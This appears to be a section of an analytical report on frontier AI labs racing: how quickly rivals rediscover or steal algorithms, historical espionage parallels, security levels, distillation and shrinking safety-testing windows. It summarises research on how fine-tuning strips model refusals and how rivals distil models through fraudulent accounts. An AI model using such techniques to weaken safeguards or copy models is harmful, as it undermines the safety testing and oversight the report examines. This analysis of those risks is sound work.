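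Researchers overestimate how likely rivals are to beat them to publication. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists for the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, but the actual figure was 3%. The biologists also expected to lose 59% of their citations if scooped, when the real loss was 21%. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein predict that the most promising projects attract the most rivals and so are the most rushed. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that, as predicted, teams working on the most contested proteins deposited their results two months sooner, and that their work was significantly worse. If lab leaders overestimate competition in the same way, they will cut safety time to beat rivals who do not exist.

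### How long a secret lasts

Lab A also needs to know when a rival will find the algorithm, since premise 1 says "soon". Suppose that k rivals are looking for it and that each finds it at a rate of r per month. Together they find it at a rate of kr, so the expected wait until the first of them succeeds is

1 / (kr)

If four rivals each succeed at a rate of 5% a month, the expected wait for the first success is 1 / (4 × 0.05), or five months. For k rivals with a monthly success rate of r each, the chance that at least one succeeds within t months is 1 − e^(−krt).

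| Rivals | Rate for each rival | Expected wait | Chance of rediscovery within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% a month | 20 months | 26% |
| 4 | 5% a month | 5 months | 70% |
| 4 | 1% a month | 25 months | 21% |
| 4 | 0.5% a month | 50 months | 11% |

At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, an algorithm that doubles efficiency adds about 4.6 months to Lab A's lead. Lab A keeps that extra lead for five months on average in the second row and for about four years in the last row, by which time the algorithm may well be obsolete.

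The 5% rate is only an illustration, and it is high, since it implies a 91% chance that somebody rediscovers the idea within a year. Clancy's example for an important scientific paper uses 10% a year, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody finds the idea in twenty years. For an ordinary paper, at 2 to 3% a year, that chance is 54 to 67%. Frontier labs put far more people and money into far fewer problems than a typical scientific field does, so their rate should be higher, but nobody has measured it.

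Lab A should therefore work with a range. If it has four rivals and thinks monthly rates of 5% and 0.5% per rival are equally likely, the chance of rediscovery within six months is the average of 70% and 11%, about 41%. The expected wait is 27.5 months, which could make the risk in the first six months seem much lower than it is.

The formula also assumes that no rival has the algorithm yet. If five equally good labs start looking at the same time and all keep their results secret, each has a one in five chance of being first. When Lab A discovers the algorithm, there would then be an 80% chance that a rival already has it. A lab that started early, or that has better researchers or more chips, can expect better odds.

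### Parallel discoveries in AI

Speculative decoding is one of the clearest cases of independent discovery in AI. A language model normally writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A rule for accepting or replacing the drafted tokens keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had written alone.

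Leviathan, Kalman and Matias of Google Research posted *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* on 30 November 2022. Their method made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times as fast. On 2 February 2023 a team at DeepMind, which had the same parent company, posted *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, which reported a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on a 70-billion-parameter model. The DeepMind team wrote that it had developed the same core idea concurrently and independently.

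The two papers appeared nine weeks apart. The two teams seem to have discovered the method independently, but both could build on a closely related 2018 paper from Google researchers, which had already proposed predicting several tokens at once and then checking them. Both teams also had the same reason to look for the method, since large models had become expensive to run.

Two labs' papers on sparse attention appeared closer together. Attention relates each token in a transformer to the earlier ones, and the computation it needs grows quickly as texts get longer. In February 2025, DeepSeek posted *Native Sparse Attention* and Moonshot posted *MoBA: Mixture of Block Attention for Long-Context LLMs*, two days apart. Both methods divide the text into blocks and let each token attend closely to only a few blocks that the model selects. DeepSeek added a compressed summary of the whole text and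 a window on the most recent tokens. Moonshot borrowed its way of choosing blocks from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few parts of a network.

Neither lab could have read the other's paper and run the experiments in two days, so neither copied from the other's paper, though ideas could still have spread through private conversations. Researchers had been publishing forms of sparse attention since 2019, so much of the groundwork was again public.

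A third case shows how much Merton's condition about attention matters. In February 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and rewards each one relative to the others. The original version averages the training signal over the length of each answer, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, from Sea AI Lab and its university partners, both identified this problem in March 2025. The papers appeared about a week apart and proposed similar but not identical corrections. The formula had been public for thirteen months, but the two teams corrected it only after DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, had made GRPO one of the most closely studied methods in AI.

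### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1 is the most useful case for a lab with a secret, because OpenAI tried to hide how it had trained the model. When it released a preview on 12 September 2024, OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing, and that results improved with both more training and more time to think. But it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

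DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, both with technical reports that describe similar methods. Both teams rewarded the model mainly for reaching answers that a program or another model could check. They compared each answer with the average for other attempts at the same question, instead of training a separate network to estimate how well the model was doing. Neither team used the elaborate search over possible reasoning steps that many outsiders had suspected was behind o1. DeepSeek reported that it had tried such a search but couldn't make it work at scale.

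The two Chinese labs released their reports on the same day, so neither report can have been copied from the other. The labs were less independent of OpenAI. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But every rival had seen the o1 announcement by then, and a team that knows an approach works can continue through months of poor results that might otherwise have made it stop.

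Much of the relevant research was also public before o1. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) showed that a model can improve by training on its own written reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer, and DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1. No rival released a comparable model during the roughly ten months that OpenAI kept o1 secret, but several did within a few months of the announcement. This suggests that the announcement mattered more than the published papers, although a rival may also have been doing similar work in secret.

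Buck gives a contrary example. In March 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Buck says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. This suggests that the three labs discovered the laws independently, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have inherited part of the idea from the same research. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and some of them had worked on OpenAI's earlier scaling laws.

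If what Buck heard is right, OpenAI had one secret that its rivals already knew and another, the method behind o1, that it wrongly believed they knew. A lab that assumes its rivals already know all its insights would be wrong about the most important kind, like the method behind o1.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

Historians have spent decades on a similar question, whether Soviet physicists discovered the design of the hydrogen bomb independently, and still disagree. In March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam described a design in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952. Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich, arrived at the same principle in the spring of 1954 and tested their bomb on 22 November 1955. The Soviet Union was about three years behind at both steps.

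Sakharov's memoirs support independent discovery. He recalled that several members of the Soviet team reached the idea at about the same time. The team had also spent years on a different design, the "layer cake", and tested a version in August 1953, which it would have had little reason to do if it had understood the American method.

Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that the Soviets could have worked out the method from debris of the 1952 test, because its chemistry would show how strongly the fuel had been compressed. Soviet veterans denied having useful samples. According to Sakharov, the team collected snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrate down the drain. Spies had also given the Soviets earlier American ideas, including a 1946 design that used radiation in a related way, and historians dispute how much that helped.

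Even without debris or spies, the Soviet team knew that the Americans had set off explosions far larger than the layer cake could practically produce, including one on 1 March 1954, shortly before the Soviet breakthrough. This knowledge probably encouraged them to look for a different design.

Historians with memoirs and archives cannot settle the matter, so Lab A has little hope of learning within weeks why Lab B's new model resembles its own. The case also suggests that hiding a method can delay rivals even when everyone knows that it works. The Soviet Union, despite an enormous effort, needed three years to catch up, while DeepSeek needed four months after o1. DeepSeek could start from a large public literature and test an idea by training a model, which is far quicker than designing and exploding a bomb.

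### Whether secrecy and AI researchers change the rate

We know that speculative decoding and sparse attention were discovered independently because both teams published. If Lab A found an algorithm in 2023, kept it secret and no rival ever found it, nobody outside Lab A would know. The published cases therefore make rediscovery look more common than it is among secret algorithms. Labs also have more reason to publish an idea when they think rivals already have it.

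Secrecy may also slow rediscovery by reducing what teams have in common. Clancy describes two periods when politics separated scientists. After the First World War began, the share of citations to enemy work fell by 85%, and the topics of papers on the two sides grew less similar each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians went far ahead in some fields that Americans had barely developed. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, said that a problem had stumped him for twenty years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that scientists there had done a lot of work on it.

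Some parallel discoveries happened despite isolation. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists Cook's theorem, a founding result about hard computational problems, as a simultaneous discovery. Stephen Cook published it in North America in 1971, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in the Soviet Union in 1973. The theorem was central to its field, which again fits the pattern that more people independently discover important ideas.

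Frontier labs are much less isolated than Cold War mathematicians were. Their staff move between labs and talk to each other, and Chinese labs still publish many of their methods. But if the leading labs publish less each year, their research should gradually diverge, and a rate of rediscovery estimated from the years before 2023 will be too high for later years.

AI systems that do research may push the rate up again. They can try many more ideas than people can, and if several labs use similar models, those models may suggest similar experiments. If AI tripled the rate at which each of four rivals finds an algorithm, from 5% to 15% a month, the expected wait until the first rival finds it would fall from five months to about 1.7. A shortage of chips for experiments could make the gain smaller.

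If rivals rediscovered a secret sooner, that would not by itself make it less valuable relative to the pace of the field. If all algorithmic research went three times as fast, an insight that doubles efficiency would be worth about 1.5 months of progress instead of 4.6, and Lab A would hold it alone for about a third as long. But some safety work may not speed up at all. If Lab A's tests take twelve months however fast research goes, rivals would have time to rediscover several of its algorithms before the tests finished.

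## How algorithms pass between labs by theft, leaks and copied outputs

Lab B can also get an algorithm through a leak from Lab A. An insight leaks when it passes from one lab to another without permission, whether a hacker steals it, an employee takes it to a new job or somebody mentions it at dinner. Leaks matter most for insights that a rival is unlikely to find alone. If Lab B would find an algorithm at a rate of 5% a month, an immediate leak gives it the algorithm 20 months early on average. At 0.5% a month, the average is 200 months. Either way, Lab A loses at most the lead that the algorithm gave it. For an algorithm that doubles efficiency, that lead is about 4.6 months at the sixfold yearly rate of progress.

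### What a rival can take

A rival can take an insight, the code that carries it out, a model's weights or a model's outputs.

| What the rival takes | What it saves | What the rival still needs | Safety work that is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insight | The search for the idea | Code, data, chips, engineers and a full training run | Tests of the model that the rival trains |
| Code | The search and much of the engineering | Data, chips and people who understand the code | Tests of the model that the rival trains |
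| Weights | The whole cost of training | Chips to run the model, and methods to build the next one | Filters and monitors that run outside the model |
| Outputs | Part of post-training | A base model of its own | Any safe behaviour that the copied answers don't show |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights as ideas that a person could share in a 30-minute call, including knowledge of what does not work. If Lab B learns that Lab A tried three approaches and gave up on two, it can save the chips and weeks it would have used on those two.

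Documents usually leave out tacit skill, which people have but can't fully write down. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had built one from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. Tacit skill probably matters less for AI code, since a computer runs a copied program exactly as it ran the original. But someone who steals the code still has to adapt it to different chips and data, and notice when a training run is going wrong.

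Safety work often doesn't transfer either. A stolen model may still refuse dangerous requests, but its new owner can train it further, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Some insights do improve safety. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained it before publication could have used it to make every later model more useful and better aligned.

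### How secrets get out

The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker took details from staff discussions about the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. An intruder can therefore get technical insights without accessing the model weights.

Weights can leak without an intrusion when a lab gives many people access, because any one of those people can share the file. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

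Insiders don't need to break in because they already have access. Staff who change jobs are harder to stop, because most of what they take with them is legal to take. California, where many frontier labs are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers may use their general skills at a new lab but not their old employer's trade secrets, and someone who has spent three years on one problem may find it hard to separate the two. They also bring tacit skills that a stolen document wouldn't contain.

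Employees can reveal too much about a lab's algorithms at conferences or parties without any bad intent. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human channels, including this one, as their greatest concern. A lab can also give away an insight by releasing a product, as OpenAI did when rivals learned from its release of o1 that its approach to reasoning worked.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

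A lab can keep a model's weights on a few servers and limit how much data leaves them. In an earlier RAND study, from 2024, the second of five security levels already bars weights from laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a lab can't restrict insights in the same way, because they exist in code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads.

Four properties determine how exposed an insight is. A short idea is easier to steal than a large system. When more employees need an idea, more people could reveal it. Where staff keep it, such as on a slide or in someone's memory, affects how a thief might reach it. Outsiders can infer some insights from a model's behaviour, but not others.

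Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect from theft. The central idea of the transformer, for example, is valuable but short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, in nine categories ranging from software flaws to bribery and supply chains. The earlier study of weights already included 38 of them. Most of the six additions concern people who talk, people who leave and work that others can watch. The list also includes internal AI tools, a newer danger. A coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might show one team's secret to another.

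The experts thought an amateur with $1,000 could use several of these methods, because they depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Lab A should therefore not assume that only a foreign intelligence service could steal its algorithm.

### What stronger security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only the groups they need.

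| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on key computers | Minimal |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing by need, exit procedures for departing staff | Minimal |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, screening of new staff | Noticeable |
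| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Isolated networks, two-person access, limits on travel and remote work | Labs have to change how they operate |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and state support | No remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment, possibly living quarters on site | Security takes priority over convenience and running systems |

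The higher levels slow research because researchers often combine ideas from several areas, which is difficult if nobody may enter more than one top compartment, and because colleagues can't help with problems they aren't allowed to hear about. Nobody has quantified the slowdown. The 20 experts at the RAND workshop largely agreed that strong measures were expensive but necessary against capable states. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one of them had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge threats than research delays.

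Lab A can at least calculate how much delay it should accept. Suppose that stronger security slows its research by a fraction s for T months and lowers the chance of losing an insight by d. If the insight is worth V months of lead, the cost equals the benefit when

s = dV / T

For an insight worth 4.6 months, security that cuts the chance of a leak from 100% to 50% breaks even over a year if it slows the lab by 0.5 × 4.6 / 12, or 19%. The break-even slowdown rises to 64% for an insight worth 15.4 months, which is a tenfold efficiency gain when efficiency grows sixfold a year. Protecting several insights at once would justify a larger slowdown, while a lower initial risk of theft would justify a smaller one because security would prevent less loss.

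The highest security levels also take years to prepare. They need special buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers, and perhaps government help. A lab that finds an important algorithm today can't reach level 5 in time to protect it, since the algorithm may be obsolete by then.

### Three cases in American courts

The clearest finding of theft is against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. A San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of taking hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

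On 20 August a federal judge overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding his convictions for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence of deliberate collusion with the Chinese government.

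In October the United States nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The case shows that an insider could take a great deal of material. It provides little evidence about algorithms, because the documents mainly concerned chips and the systems around them, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any rival had trained a better model.

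Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken secrets to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that the complaint identified eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI had not alleged facts showing that the former employees used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

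In June the judge dismissed xAI's revised suit against OpenAI for good. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew the former xAI engineer might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). She also ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

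The court ruled on whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI, which leaves open whether useful knowledge moved between the labs. A lab can win such a case even if it learned something from the people it hired.

In the third case, which is still open, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. Officials called this an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, but the criminal complaint contains no explanation of what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. OpenAI has seen no sign that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

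The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026)). Later that month the judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence said prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence for their theory of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for treating the investigation as finished; the trial should begin in January 2027 (凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026)).

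No court has found, in any of the three cases, that a rival lab trained a better model with another lab's secret. This is only weak evidence that such theft is rare, because a case reaches court only if the victim notices the theft, can prove it and is willing to discuss its secrets with lawyers.

### Distillation

Labs use distillation on their own models as well as on their rivals'. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the resulting model solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

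Copying can be very cheap if the goal is modest. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. In a small comparison, Alpaca's answers resembled the OpenAI model's. The team warned that it had not designed adequate safety measures and that Alpaca was not ready for general use.

Two models can give similar answers yet differ greatly in ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters were impressed, but on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT. Those experiments came before reasoning models, and a student model seems to learn much more from the long worked solutions that reasoning models produce.

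Distillation also does little to support premise 1, because copied answers don't reveal how Lab A trained its model. If Lab B matched Lab A's scores this way, it would fall behind again when Lab A used its new algorithm in the next model.

Lab B can't copy a model from its outputs until it can use the model. If Lab A keeps a model internal for five months and Lab B then needs three months to collect answers and train on them, Lab B's copy arrives eight months after Lab A built the original.

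On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The accusation is not a court finding. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

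Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

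Earlier figures from Anthropic suggest that the importance of copying outputs varies between companies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples that the company used to train its small models. However, a few well-chosen answers can improve a model more than many ordinary ones, and DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies.

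DeepSeek has denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, the company acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that may include text written by other companies' AI. Chinese labs have also published methods they could not have learned from another model's answers, such as the two forms of sparse attention from February 2025. The public evidence therefore suggests that, at least for algorithms, distillation is one of several reasons the gap has narrowed rather than the main one. It may explain more of the narrowing in test scores.

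### What Soviet spies saved

The best-studied theft of technical secrets is the Soviet Union's theft of the atomic bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the British bomb project and then, from August 1944, at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, before the first test, Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave the Soviets information about the same design, so Soviet scientists could compare the two accounts.

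The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, which implies that spying saved roughly one and a half to three years. Both estimates cover all the spies, so Fuchs's share is uncertain.

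The Soviet team's own work supports this range. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, later recalled that his laboratory had developed a better design of its own while preparing the copy. The team tested it in September 1951, about two years after the first bomb. The test doesn't show exactly when they would have succeeded without spies, because by then they had learned from building the copy.

The spies did not save more time because the Soviet Union needed more than a design. Holloway describes a shortage of uranium as a major constraint, and the country had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants before it had enough plutonium for a single bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, also suspected that the intelligence might be a trick. Scientists had to check it, often without knowing where it came from. An AI lab can create similar doubts by planting false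 information, which is one of RAND's measures at level 4.

Experience did not remove these limits either. Several British scientists, including William Penney, who led the design of Britain's bomb, had worked at Los Alamos. Britain still took five years and nine months, from January 1947 to October 1952, to develop and test its first bomb, while the American project had taken just under three years. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) points out that countries that developed the bomb later usually took longer than the United States had, although they knew more at the start.

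A rival with few chips is in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union was, because it can steal an algorithm and still have to wait for the hardware to use it. The comparison is less reassuring when Lab B is another frontier lab. It already has the chips, the data and an experienced team, so it could be held back mainly by the missing idea, and theft might save it nearly all the work of finding that idea.

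### Telling theft from independent discovery

Suppose Lab B releases a model four months after Lab A's discovery, and it seems to use the same algorithm. Lab A can update its suspicion with Bayes' rule:

odds of theft after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if theft occurred / chance if it did not)

Suppose Lab A initially puts the chance that Lab B stole its algorithm at 20%, or odds of one to four. Lab A thinks Lab B had an 80% chance of releasing this soon if it stole the algorithm and a 40% chance if it found it independently. The early release is twice as likely under theft, so the odds rise to one to two, or a 33% chance of theft. An early release is therefore weak evidence of theft, because good researchers working on the same problem might also have finished by then.

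Shared mistakes and arbitrary choices are much stronger evidence of copying. Two teams may choose the same efficient method because it works, but they are unlikely to make the same pointless error. If Lab A thought there was a 20% chance that Lab B had stolen its code, and then found one of its own errors in Lab B's code, its suspicion would rise sharply. It would reach about 93% if Lab A thought the error had a 50% chance of appearing there after theft and a 1% chance otherwise. But Lab A can rarely look for this evidence, because Lab B keeps its code secret too.

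A model's outputs can also be misleading evidence of copying. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. DeepSeek might have trained V3 on answers collected from ChatGPT, but the web already contained many of ChatGPT's answers, so V3 could also have learned to do this from ordinary web pages.

A 2026 dispute in biology raised the same problem. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

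Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Both groups could have reached the result through similar searches of DNA data. Outsiders would need Anthropic's records of the search to judge between these explanations, and even the records might not show why a researcher looked in a particular place.

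Premise 1 is true whether Lab B stole the algorithm or discovered it, but how Lab B got it affects what Lab A should expect next. If Lab B stole it, Lab A's other secrets may be at risk too, and Lab B may not be able to produce the next advance itself. If Lab B discovered it independently, its researchers may soon find something that Lab A has missed.

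## How labs act when they believe a rival is close

Lab A will seldom know for certain whether Lab B has its algorithm, so it has to set a date for its next training run based on what it believes about Lab B.

### From a signal to a changed schedule

A lab's reaction usually starts when a rival releases a model, tops a benchmark or hires a well-known researcher, or when somebody passes on a rumour. The lab's staff then estimate how far behind the rival is. Investors, employees and officials press for a response, managers bring the training run forward, and testers get whatever time is left.

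| Step | Example | How error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Lab B tops a benchmark | People spread news of successes more readily than news of failures |
| Estimate | Lab A decides that Lab B is two months behind | Lab A has to guess how long Lab B held its model back and how much it gained from distillation |
| Pressure | Investors ask why Lab A is not in first place | Investors and officials see public rankings, not internal models |
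| Schedule | Lab A trains three months sooner | Lab A assumes that Lab B will not speed up in reply |
| Testing | Testers get three weeks instead of eight | Managers can count the weeks saved but not the faults that testers would have found |

Lab A can underestimate its lead even if its estimate for each rival is unbiased. Suppose it has four rivals, each six months behind, and its estimates of the gaps have random errors with a standard deviation of two months. If Lab A sets its schedule by whichever rival looks closest, it will plan, on average, for a rival 3.9 months behind. With a standard deviation of three months, the average falls to 2.9 months. A lab that reacts to the most alarming estimate will therefore hurry too much, and the bias grows with the number of rivals it watches.

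A lab can also remain under pressure to move fast after it stops believing a rival is close. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. Investors with that much at stake want a lab to lead whether its rival is two months behind or ten. Governments also have reasons to push. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

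Testing can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it, because it comes last and any earlier delay reduces the time left for it. If Lab A promises a release on 1 June and expects training to end on 6 April, it has eight weeks for tests. If training overruns by five weeks and the release date doesn't change, testers have three weeks.

### A rumour about a mathematics problem

OpenAI has published an unusually precise record of how it reacted to news of a rival. The news concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and predict infinite speeds.

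According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They started work on all the open ones, using an internal model that OpenAI had been training only since 28 August. After early progress on a related question, they moved their agents to Navier–Stokes, with about 10,000 running at once in the group that succeeded. The agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model took 17 more hours to convert it into a form a computer could check. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

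The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a version of the problem for fluids without friction. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but none for the prize problem itself. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. It had acted on the rumour the day it heard it and corrected its estimate about five days later, too late to change anything.

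The mistake also led to a real advance that the supposed leaders did not have. Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend longer on a readable write-up, but then brought their release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop", Quanta Magazine reports. Each group sped up because of the other, and the quality of one group's work suffered.

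The episode is good evidence that a lab will move large resources within days on a rumour, but much weaker evidence about safety. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout, and a four-day search for a proof costs far less than a new training run. Besides rivalry, OpenAI was responding to a sudden improvement in its own model, and Altman gave a milder explanation for the effort: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

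### Shorter testing windows

Reports of reduced safety testing time go back to at least April 2025, when the *Financial Times* described how OpenAI had shortened its tests. According to Swan's summary of the newspaper's account in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, eight people familiar with the process said that testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, while some had less than a week with the reasoning model o3. METR had three weeks with o3 and warned that more thorough testing would probably reveal further abilities or risks. METR also tested an earlier version of the model, although OpenAI said that the versions were "basically identical".

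Comparing six months with less than a week exaggerates the change, because the first figure is the whole testing period for one model and the second is the shortest individual testing period for another. METR's three weeks is a better figure for a serious outside evaluation, and it is still much shorter than six months. Some of the lost time may not have mattered, because OpenAI had begun to automate part of its testing, and a lab can learn more from a week of automated tests than from a week of manual ones. But METR's warning suggests that automation had not made up for the lost time.

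Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that the time given to some outside testers had continued to shrink, from weeks to days. They also had less access during that time, because several teams often shared one connection to a model and reached its usage cap before their time ran out. Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a demanding hacking test might require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

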